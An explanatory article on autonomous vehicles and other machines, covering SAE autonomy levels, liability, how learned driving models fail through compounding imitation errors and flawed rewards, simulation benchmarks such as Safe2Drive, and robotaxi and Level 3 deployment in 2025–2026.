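# Safety and liability when autonomous machines act on learned decision models

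## Autonomous machines, levels of autonomy and liability: the basic ideas

An autonomous machine carries out a physical task, such as driving a passenger across a city or hauling ore out of a mine, without a person directing each movement. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, but some trucks, tractors, ships, factory robots and surgical equipment are also autonomous. Many of these machines now choose their movements with a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than from rules someone wrote. This makes it harder to show that a machine is safe enough to use and to decide who pays when it hurts someone. Both problems depend on how the machine and the people around it share decisions.

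A driverless taxi may come upon unannounced road works blocking its lane. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, includes almost exactly this case as an example. It is published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards. In the example, the vehicle cannot get past the works and signals this to a remote assistant, a person somewhere else who sends back a new path. The vehicle follows that path and completes the trip. The vehicle's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, does all the driving, including the steering.

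The assistant chose the path round the road works, but the ADS chose the speed, the gap to the cones and the moment to pull out. Engineers had earlier picked the data that shaped those choices, and a company had decided to run taxis in that part of the city. A technical report on medical equipment from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) offers a useful way to separate the parts of such a decision. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the IEC report rates a machine on four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. At the road works, the assistant generated and selected the path, and the ADS executed it and monitored the result. In an ordinary lane change, the ADS does all four.

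### Written rules, learned models and advice

An engineer could write the taxi's response to a closed lane as a rule, such as "stop if there is a cone within twenty metres ahead". After an accident, an investigator could read that rule, check whether the car followed it, and debate whether twenty metres was a sensible distance. A learned model contains no such rule. Training adjusts a very large number of parameters until the model's outputs fit the examples or earn a good score, and its response to the cones depends on all those parameters together. Engineers can test the model and record its inputs and outputs, but the reason for a particular swerve may not exist in any form a person can read. Real machines often combine the two approaches, with a learned model proposing movements and hand-written rules limiting them.

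It also matters where a model's output goes. A truck driver can ignore a route that a model suggests. But when the output goes to brakes, steering or a robot's joints, a mistake takes physical effect unchecked unless the designers have put a person or a checking device in between. J3016 defines driving automation as performing part or all of the driving on a sustained basis and responding to events on the road. This excludes conventional cruise control, which holds a speed regardless of the traffic. It also excludes systems that only warn the driver or step in for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking, because the driver's job stays the same.

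Neither distinction corresponds closely to levels of autonomy, which describe how tasks are divided between person and machine, not how the machine makes its choices. *Surgery 4.0*, a paper on automation in operating rooms, puts laser eye surgery at its second-highest grade of surgical autonomy, yet the lasers run a programmed sequence after the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. Conversely, a car's lane-centring feature can run on a learned model while the driver has to watch the road constantly.

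### The SAE levels

J3016 sorts driving features into six levels, based mostly on who watches the road while the feature is on and who must respond when it cannot continue.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road? | Who must respond when the system cannot continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn or briefly intervene | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
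| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All the driving, under defined conditions | System | A person ready to take over |
| 4 | All the driving, under defined conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The system takes over watching the road from the driver between Levels 2 and 3, and takes over the duty to respond when something goes wrong between Levels 3 and 4. The other steps change how much of the driving the system does, or where it can do it.

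Level 3 is awkward because the person in the driver's seat need not supervise but must stay receptive, which SAE International compares to being able to notice a fire alarm without having been watching it. If a radar sensor fails, the system alerts the person and goes on driving for at least several seconds, perhaps more slowly. The person must also react to evident faults that set off no alert, such as a front tyre bursting and dragging the car sideways, but mirror glass dropping out of its housing does not count as evident. Level 3 therefore relies on someone who may be absorbed in a film to understand the traffic again quickly enough, and a few seconds may be too short in dense, fast-moving traffic.

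SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, current edition September 2026) keeps the six levels but replaces short names such as "conditional" and "high" driving automation with plainer descriptions. In the new descriptions, a Level 3 system drives within set limits and a person takes over after an alert or an obvious fault in the vehicle, while at Level 4 human driving is not needed to mitigate risk. These one-line descriptions are meant to aid understanding, and the full definitions appear elsewhere in the document.

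### Operating domain, fallback and minimal risk condition

Features at Levels 1 to 4 all have limits on where and when they work. The operating domain (J3016's "operational design domain") is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the feature, such as road types, places, speeds, weather, light and the presence of lane markings. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along prescribed roads. J3016 requires Level 3 and 4 features to enforce these limits themselves and not engage outside them. It does not require this of Level 1 and 2 features, so the driver may have to know the limits.

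A level means little without its operating domain. Airport shuttles on fenced tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder task, despite its lower level. A company may also limit the domain for non-technical reasons, such as restricting its vehicles to districts where it expects revenue or can manage the risk.

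Fallback is the response when a failure stops the system from doing its part reliably, or when the vehicle is about to leave its operating domain. At Level 3 a person performs it, by taking over the driving or stopping the vehicle. At Levels 4 and 5 the automated driving system (ADS) must be able to do it alone. For example, a vehicle in a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, pull on to the shoulder, park and call for help.

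The vehicle in that example has reached a minimal risk condition, which the 2021 edition defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This is the best stop the system can manage in the circumstances, but the place is not necessarily safe. Depending on the failure, the vehicle may stop in a live lane, where a stationary car is a hazard. Some Level 3 features can also reach a minimal risk condition when there is a clear shoulder beside them, but they remain Level 3 because they cannot do so every time.

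### Ships, surgical robots and machines off the road

J3016 covers vehicles on roads open to the public, so it excludes haul trucks in closed mines, tractors in fields, ships and surgical robots. Other bodies have drawn up their own scales, and similar level numbers on different scales can refer to quite different arrangements between human and machine.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy, listed in its *Autonomous shipping*, for a study of autonomous ships. These degrees mix who controls the ship with where the people are. In surgery, researchers adapted a scale from road vehicles. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used one version to grade every surgical robot that the United States Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. In mining and earth-moving,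 the international standard ISO 17757 (2019) separates autonomous machines from semi-autonomous ones, which need an operator's active control for part of the work, but it has no scale of levels.

| Machines | Who watches? | Who responds when the machine cannot continue? | Main difference from the SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships (IMO, Degrees 1–4) | Crew at Degree 1; people at another location at Degrees 2 and 3; the ship's own system at Degree 4 | Crew at Degrees 1 and 2; people elsewhere at Degree 3; no named person at Degree 4 | Steering from afar counts as a higher degree |
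| Surgical robots (Levels 0–5) | Surgeon up to Level 4 | Surgeon up to Level 4 | Level 4 still has a supervisor |
| Mining and earth-moving machines (ISO 17757) | The machine's system, in autonomous mode | Not graded | Two classes, with no ladder of levels |

At Degree 3 a ship has nobody on board, but a person controls it remotely. J3016 does not treat remote driving as automation, so a car that someone steered from an office would be at Level 0. The surgical scale, like the ship scale, counts remote control as a level of autonomy. At its Level 1 the surgeon directs every movement through a console, and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at that level and 6% are at Level 3.

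Readers used to the levels for cars are most likely to misread Level 4 in surgery. *Surgery 4.0* keeps a supervising surgeon at every level from 2 to 4, while *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes Level 4 as a system that completes whole procedures with minimal human intervention. Under both descriptions someone is still there to step in, whereas the passenger in a Level 4 taxi may be asleep.

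### What a level does not measure

The maker of a driving feature assigns its level. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish the level of a given feature, so the level describes what the maker intended the system and the user to do. Poor performance does not change the level. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still has the role of being ready to take over, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. A higher level does not mean a better feature, and J3016, the SAE standard that defines the levels, does not allow fractions such as 2.5.

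A system's level of autonomy therefore doesn't tell us its crash rate. A Level 2 feature with an attentive driver may be safer than a badly built Level 4 system, or less safe, and only evidence from their use can settle which. The 2026 edition explicitly states that it is not a safety standard. The ship rules seem to require more, since the draft code in NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* reserves "autonomous" for ships with equipment or systems that designers have both built and proved to run without human assistance.

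The public uses the levels in ways J3016 was not designed for. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale and found that it plays a part in decisions about which car to buy. They also found a gap between what it covers and what those groups need, though they conceded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to produce. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical. In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), he argued that consumers need something they can grasp from a single picture, and proposed sorting features by who is responsible for driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters. The plainer wording of 2026 moves some way towards his position because it explains when people will have to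 drive, but it does not cover who is responsible for a crash.

### Negligence, product liability and the parties

J3016 assigns technical roles and warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may mean something else in law. In discussions of liability, the maker is the company that designs and sells the machine or its driving system. The operator is the person or business that runs it, such as a taxi company or a farmer. One company may be both. An insurer pays claims under a policy in return for premiums, and may then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

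Suppose the taxi at the road works injures a worker while following the assistant's path. Negligence is liability for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care. The assistant might have been negligent in sending the path without checking the camera images, or the operator in giving each assistant too many vehicles to look after. Under strict product liability, the maker is liable if a defect in the driving system caused the injury, even if its engineers were careful.

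Learned models complicate claims of both negligence and product defect. Careful engineers can still produce a model that responds badly to an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, and an injured worker may struggle to identify a defect among millions of parameters. The level of autonomy matters mostly because it indicates who had which job. A Level 2 car always has a driver whose conduct a court can examine. A Level 4 taxi may carry nobody who had any duty to act, so a claim about its driving will usually be against the companies behind it.

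## How a learned model chooses an action, and how it goes wrong

A driverless taxi repeats the same loop several times a second. Its sensors record the surroundings, and software estimates what is there, predicts what other road users will do next and plans a path. A controller converts the path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. Learned models now do much of this work. Because each action changes what the sensors record next, a small mistake can lead to a larger one.

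In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, describes how its driverless taxis choose actions. One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, runs alongside it and can help in unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the lanes may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict how other road users will move and to generate trajectories, which are paths with timings. A separate safety filter checks each trajectory.

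Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and reason poorly about space without help, so the faster component handles immediate reactions. The company's best models are also too big to run in the vehicle, so engineers train smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large ones do, and one of these drives the car.

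### Modular and end-to-end systems

Engineers traditionally built a driving system as a sequence of modules, such as object detection, movement prediction and planning. They gave each module its own objective and could test it separately. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a detection module can score well on a measure that has little to do with good driving, and that each module discards information a later one might have used.

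End-to-end training adjusts every stage of the system according to how well the car ends up driving. In the narrowest version, a single network turns camera pixels directly into steering commands, but most current systems keep some intermediate outputs, such as objects or lane maps. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo uses "end-to-end" to describe a way of training, not a design. It also reports that Tesla dropped its modular code a couple of years earlier. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the old approach was much easier to debug but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". Waymo argues that a network that goes straight from pixels to steering is too opaque for driverless use. Both companies are defending their own products, and Understanding AI suspects that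 the real differences are smaller than either admits.

The form of the output probably matters more for safety than the label. Software can check a planned trajectory for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it. A steering angle alone is much harder to check because its effect depends on the car's speed and position.

Vision-language-action models process images and text and also produce movements. Developers use them for driving and for robot arms, which a person might instruct in ordinary words. These models may cope better with unfamiliar scenes because they draw on general knowledge. However, Guan and colleagues warn that such a model can give a persuasive explanation and still drive badly. The explanation is another output of the model, so it may not describe what caused the movement.

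### What training optimises

Imitation learning fits a model to recordings of an expert, usually a human driver or a person guiding a robot. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs an observation o (what the sensors recorded) with the action a that the expert took. Training adjusts the model, written π, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs

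This quantity measures how closely the model's actions match the expert's. It has no term for collisions, so an error that would kill someone may count no more than a harmless error of the same size.

Reinforcement learning instead lets the model act, usually in simulation, and scores the results. The designers choose a reward r for each step, such as points for progress and a penalty for a crash, and training seeks the model with the highest expected total over T steps:

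maximise J(π) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

With reinforcement learning, the model can discover good actions that no expert demonstrated, but somebody has to define a numerical reward for good driving. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that for many tasks it is easier to demonstrate the right behaviour than to write a reward for it. Developers often combine imitation and reinforcement learning. Waymo relied heavily on recordings of human driving in its earlier years and now also trains its driving system by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

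### Why small imitation errors grow

A model that copies an expert almost perfectly can still drive badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard argument. Suppose a trip lasts T steps and, in the situations an expert gets into, the model picks a wrong action with probability e at each step. Each step on which the car does the wrong thing adds 1 to the trip's penalty.

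The chance of at least one mistake during the trip is at most e × T. In the worst case, that mistake takes the car somewhere the expert never went, such as half out of its lane. The training data contain no example of how to get back, so the model goes on making mistakes until the trip ends, up to T in all. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most eT × T, or eT².

If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the average number of steps lost is about half this bound, because the first mistake comes, on average, around the middle of the trip. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the exact terms of this average. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and the car then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The table adds up the expected losses for a model that is wrong once in a thousand steps and makes five decisions a second.

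| Length of trip | Wrong steps if the car recovers at once (eT) | Average wrong steps if it never recovers | Worst-case bound (eT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (100 steps) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 40 seconds (200 steps) | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 80 seconds (400 steps) | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

If a car never recovers from a mistake, doubling the length of its trip nearly quadruples its average loss. A buyer or regulator can therefore learn very little about a whole journey from a per-step accuracy of 99.9%.

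Theorists disagree about how often the worst case applies. Foster and colleagues proved that the loss need only grow in proportion to T if training uses the log-probability objective above, the model applies the same parameters at every step, and the model can represent a consistent expert. But their analysis counts an action as either matching the expert's or not, while a steering angle is continuous and a network almost never matches it exactly. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task unless the demonstrations are varied enough, even when the physical system tends to damp out disturbances.

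Robot developers reduce compounding errors through action chunking, in which the model predicts a short sequence of actions and the robot carries out several before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that this limits compounding when the robot and its surroundings are stable. Why it works in practice is less clear. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested it on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A model that chose one action at a time, from an observation several steps old, did as well as chunking or better. They think the delay partly reproduces the lag in human reactions, and that chunking also helps by combining predictions made from several moments.

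Collecting corrective data deals with the missing examples directly. The method that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model drive, so that it gets into its own kinds of trouble.
3. Have the expert label each situation it reached with the right action.
4. Add those labels to the data, retrain and repeat.

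The training data now include the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. This lowers the bound on added error to roughly u × e × T steps, where u is the steps of error one mistake would add if the expert took over immediately afterwards, and e is now the error rate in situations the model itself reaches. If an expert could recover from a mistake within five steps, the bound for the 80-second trip would drop from 160 steps to about 2. If nobody could recover, for example because the car has already driven off a bridge, u is close to T and the extra data don't lower the bound in this way.

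The experiments support this on a small scale. In a racing game whose track floats in space, a model trained only on a human's laps kept falling off however many laps it received, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, it stopped falling. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitating model got stuck whenever it was right against one.

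Letting a half-trained model make mistakes on a real road is dangerous, so developers do much of this training in simulation. Waymo uses a related method on its own fleet. Software flags poor driving in the logs, and the company generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data.

### Common ways to fail

Corrective data cover only the conditions that somebody recorded or simulated. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small steering networks in a simulator, some on clear weather alone and others on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. They then calculated how far each network's steering could drift as conditions changed gradually from clear to bad. They found conditions in which the clear-weather networks failed, and showed that a check at full fog or full darkness could pass a network whose worst steering came at an intermediate level.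 At 20 miles per hour, they calculated, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees lasting just under two seconds is enough to take the car out of its lane.

A model can also predict the correct action from the wrong cue. A car that is already slowing down will usually keep slowing, so a network can predict a human driver's next action fairly well from the car's speed without using the red light in the camera image. Guan and colleagues report that models using this shortcut score well in tests on recorded drives. The shortcut fails when the car approaches a red light at full speed, because nothing in the car's motion indicates that it should brake.

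With reinforcement learning, the flaw may be in the reward. Training can produce a model that only just meets a threshold in the scoring formula, regardless of what the designers intended. One standard driving score, for example, deducts the same points for a collision whether or not the car braked first. If a developer used that score as the reward, training would do little to teach the model to brake before a collision it could no longer avoid, although a slower impact might save a life.

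Some failures come from conflicts between reasonable aims. A driving model has to make progress, avoid collisions, keep to its lane and obey signals, but at road works it may have to cross a solid line to get past safely. An engineer writing rules would have to state which aim comes first. A trained model learns the order implicitly, and it may differ from one scene to the next. Guan and colleagues note that a model with too much weight on avoiding immediate collisions may freeze or crawl, which can be a hazard in traffic.

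### Safe2Drive and the limits of simulation

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in ordinary hazards. It added 100 scenarios to Bench2Drive, an established test that runs in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Of these, 75 involve work zones with layouts that follow a state transport authority's guidelines, 10 have pedestrians crossing where drivers would not expect them, and 15 have people hidden from view, such as a child behind a stationary bus. The study tested two publicly available models without retraining them. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, and SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that uses only cameras. The driving score, out of 100, combines how much of the route the car completed with deductions for infractions.

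| | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, original Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Driving score, Safe2Drive | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Success rate, original Bench2Drive | 82.10% | 67.27% |
| Success rate, Safe2Drive | 37% | 48% |
| Safe2Drive routes with a collision | 43% | 45% |

In one scenario a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child was visible in LEAD's camera images for 1.2 seconds before the impact, but the car alternated between braking and speeding up and hit the child at 20.7 kilometres per hour. With SimLingo, the child was visible for 0.65 seconds and the car hit the child at 35.9 kilometres per hour. At that speed a car covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds, so even an immediate full brake might not have avoided the child on a wet road. The clearer faults are SimLingo's approach speed and the lack of sustained braking.

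Bad weather did not explain every failure. All three of LEAD's red-light violations and four of SimLingo's six happened on clear days, though these numbers are small. SimLingo hit fixed objects on 18% of routes on clear days and 48% on stormy nights, while LEAD's rate did not rise. This difference fits the view that driving with cameras alone works less well in the dark and rain.

The falls in score are large, but part of them may reflect the difficulty of the test, because the new scenarios are harder by design and Sahu and colleagues give no score for a human driver on the same routes. They also report a stricter score, 11.85 for LEAD and 15.27 for SimLingo. Most of that further drop comes from multiplying by a measure of ride smoothness. Before that step, the figures were 36.88 and 37.58, close to the ordinary driving scores. Both are research models, so the results provide little direct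 evidence about commercial taxis, although work zones have caused failures in Waymo's taxis too.

A simulation can test whether a model recovers from its own mistakes, or whether its errors compound, only if the simulated world reacts to the model. Replaying a recorded drive shows how closely the model's choices match the human driver's, but it cannot test recovery because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the model does. In a closed-loop simulation, such as Safe2Drive's, the model's actions change what happens next. Developers also generate scenes of events too rare or dangerous to stage. Waymo (2026), for instance, has simulated its car avoiding a vehicle driving the wrong way.

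Even a good closed-loop test is only as realistic as its physics, images and simulated people. A failure is strong evidence that the model mishandles that scenario, at least in the simulator. Passing is evidence only about the scenarios tested, and that evidence weakens when the test is reused. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, warns that manufacturers may tune their vehicles to a known set of scenarios and recommends that authorities keep changing and randomising the scenarios.

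### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Judging by their makers' descriptions, commercial driverless vehicles use frozen models, whose parameters stay fixed between software releases, so a car does not learn during a journey. Waymo collects data from its fleet, retrains its models away from the road, tests the result in simulation and installs the new version only after a safety review.

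A machine that kept learning in use would adjust its own parameters, so a tractor might adapt to the soil on one farm. Each machine would then drift away from the version its maker tested, and two tractors of the same model could behave differently in the same field. A frozen model avoids this, but every vehicle in the fleet then has the same weakness until the next release. Regulators have also tended to favour frozen models. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a United Nations working party on automated vehicles took the view that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval too. European machinery law has its own term, "self-evolving behaviour", and what it covers is a legal question.

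Even with its parameters frozen, a model may make mistakes it did not make in testing when conditions change. For example, a city can repaint its lanes, or a camera lens can get scratched.

### Why there may be no faulty line of code

Suppose a taxi clips a traffic cone. If the system saves intermediate outputs, engineers can replay the event and narrow down the cause. They may find that the car never detected the cone, or that it detected the cone but planned a path too close to it. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single undivided model is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Part of the company's case against such a model is that separate components can be tested individually.

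Even after engineers find the component responsible, they won't find a faulty line of code, because the program that multiplies the inputs by the parameters did what its programmer intended. The path may have been too close to the cones because human drivers in the recordings often passed cones closely, because the reward put too much weight on progress, or because the smaller student model lost an ability the large one had. Several of these may have contributed. To fix the problem, engineers add examples or change the reward and then retrain the model. Retraining alters many parameters at once and can change how the car behaves in situations that have nothing to do with cones, so engineers have to test those situations again.

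This also fits badly with established safety engineering. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, assigns safety requirements to components whose possible failures engineers can list, and Ghalan and colleagues observe that the best-performing end-to-end models are the hardest to treat this way. Conventional code surrounds the learned model, so ordinary bugs still happen. A late sensor message or a wrong unit in the controller can also cause a crash, and in those cases an investigator may well find the faulty line of code.

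## How machines are deployed at each level of autonomy

Retraining can change how a machine behaves in situations that nobody thought to test, so companies seldom release a machine everywhere at once. They usually start with a person in charge, then let the machine work alone in a small operating domain, and widen that domain in steps. A machine's stage of deployment is separate from its level of autonomy, which stays the same when the test driver gets out.

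### From data collection to driverless work

Deployment usually begins with a person driving while the sensors record. This needs no special permission, because the person is an ordinary driver. The recordings supply training examples and maps. Aurora Innovation, which makes a driving system for heavy trucks, needs only one manual drive of a new route, according to Aurora (2026). Its software then builds most of the map with little or no human help.

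Next the model drives while a safety operator sits ready to take over. Each takeover marks a situation that the model's own choices led to, and recordings of human driving rarely contain such situations. Some authorities set a minimum distance for this stage. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) outlines the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026. Before a company can apply to run a driverless commercial service, it must log 50,000 miles with a safety driver, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and then the same distance with nobody at the wheel. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

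These distances can expose a bad system but give a regulator little evidence that a system is good. Waymo had 201 collisions over 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about six per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. At that rate, a newcomer would average 0.6 collisions in its first 100,000 miles, and one that was ten times worse would average six. The test might catch the worse system, but a clean record would not show that a newcomer matched Waymo.

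The decision to grant a permit rests largely on the DMV's judgement. The DMV must first find that the company has tested enough to show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington & Burling notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules do not define this phrase.

Driverless service then begins in a narrow domain. The California DMV's rule, the *Order to Adopt*, requires the maker to identify the domain and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The maker must also list the conditions its vehicles cannot handle, such as some kinds of weather, and describe how the vehicles respond to them. Heavy trucks may use only specified routes and must mostly keep off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less.

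### Expansion and retreat

Aurora has expanded its driverless operations one or two conditions at a time. Its first driverless release, in April 2025, covered daytime runs between Dallas and Houston. Later releases added night driving, then a route to El Paso, then Phoenix and driving in rain, fog and heavy wind. Adding bad weather mattered commercially because it had constrained Aurora's driverless work in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. Aurora says it ran more than four million tests before clearing the release that covered weather. A company can also be at two stages at once. Aurora was still making supervised deliveries to customers' own sites while its trucks were driving themselves between cities.

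In California, a company that wants to amend its permit, such as to expand its operating domain, must submit an updated safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. Covington lists seven kinds of change that trigger these requirements, including a different level of automation and different days of operation.

Robotaxi companies need separate approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the approved area can be much larger than the area they serve. In August 2026 the commission approved a large expansion for Waymo. The area in Waymo's filings then grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18, but Hubbard cautions that these figures do not show where rides took place. Waymo opens new territory more gradually. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly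 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Companies often move back one stage in only part of their operating domain. In November 2026, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all its markets after California restricted its freeway driving. It kept its service on city streets and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or driving in bad weather without shutting down the service.

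A company may put a person back on board for reasons unrelated to the driving model. Trucking Dive reported that Aurora had already run trucks with empty cabs when the truck maker PACCAR, worried about prototype parts, asked for an observer on board. In early 2026, only ten of Aurora's 30 trucks ran fully driverless, according to *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* (Jacobs, 2026).

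Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has scaled back a deployment. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* (March 2026) reported that Tesla's driverless fleet in Austin seemed to have fallen from eight cars to four. The count came from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public sightings. Four cars had gone unseen for 30 days, which could mean that Tesla had withdrawn them or that nobody had reported them.

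### Supervised cars and the retreat from Level 3

Level 2 driver assistance is the most widely sold form of driving automation. Ford, General Motors, Nissan and several other carmakers offer hands-free systems for highways, and Rivian's covers 3.5 million miles of mapped North American roads, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Some systems also work in cities, where they turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights.

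Developers are replacing the hand-written rules in these systems with end-to-end models that generate the car's movements, the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji reported in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). They can use these models across a wide range of driving conditions partly because a driver is watching. When Tesla opened its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system to Dutch customers in April 2026, drivers still had to step in when necessary, even if the car showed no sign of trouble. The driver, not Tesla, remains responsible for a crash, according to the Polish news site Interia in *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*.

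A Level 3 car lets the driver stop watching the road, but the German makers offered this only under much narrower conditions. Mercedes's Drive Pilot won German approval at the end of 2021. Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in the United States it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. In Germany it worked at up to 95 kilometres per hour, which is still slow for an autobahn. BMW's version worked only at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and not at roadworks, in rain or below 3°C.

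Both companies dropped these systems from their new flagship models in 2026. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, said in February 2025 that a Level 3 system was ready, but shelved it before any customer could buy it.

BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) quotes the company as saying that demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable". The Level 3 option cost €5,110 in Germany. BMW's newer Level 2 system costs €1,450 on the iX3 and works at up to 130 kilometres per hour, so buyers could pay less for a feature useful on far more of their journeys, provided they kept watching the road.

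Other accounts put more weight on liability. A law firm wrote in the National Law Review that some carmakers left Level 3 "precisely because of this liability risk". The firm says both the maker and the driver may face claims if, for example, the car's request for help comes too late or the driver fails to respond. The two explanations overlap, since a maker that accepts responsibility has to pay for more testing, backup hardware and legal exposure, then recover those costs from a feature that people rarely use.

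Early in 2026 a Mercedes spokesman said another system with more benefit for customers would follow in two or three years. By November the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was talking of skipping Level 3 and selling Level 4 cars after 2030, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). China's industry ministry, by contrast, gave two Level 3 cars their first conditional approvals in December 2025, though these too were limited to particular roads and speeds.

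### Robotaxis

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, with about 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. It reportedly plans to grow the fleet fivefold in 14 months (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, Waymo completed about 1.5 million rides in September 2026.

New cities begin with far fewer cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars over 860 square kilometres in the San Francisco area and just over 50 cars over 150 square kilometres in Orlando, or roughly 1.4 and 0.3 cars per square kilometre. A small fleet limits how much harm an unexpected local problem can do before engineers notice it.

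Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car. In January 2026 the monitors sat in the driver's seat in California but in the passenger seat in Texas, where they moved to the driver's seat for highways, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet reaches new milestone that should expel common complaint*. By September Tesla had removed most monitors outside the San Francisco Bay Area and reported a million miles without one in the car. Waymo had passed 200 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). An empty driver's seat is weak evidence of autonomy. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that remote human drivers had been connected to some rides that looked unsupervised.

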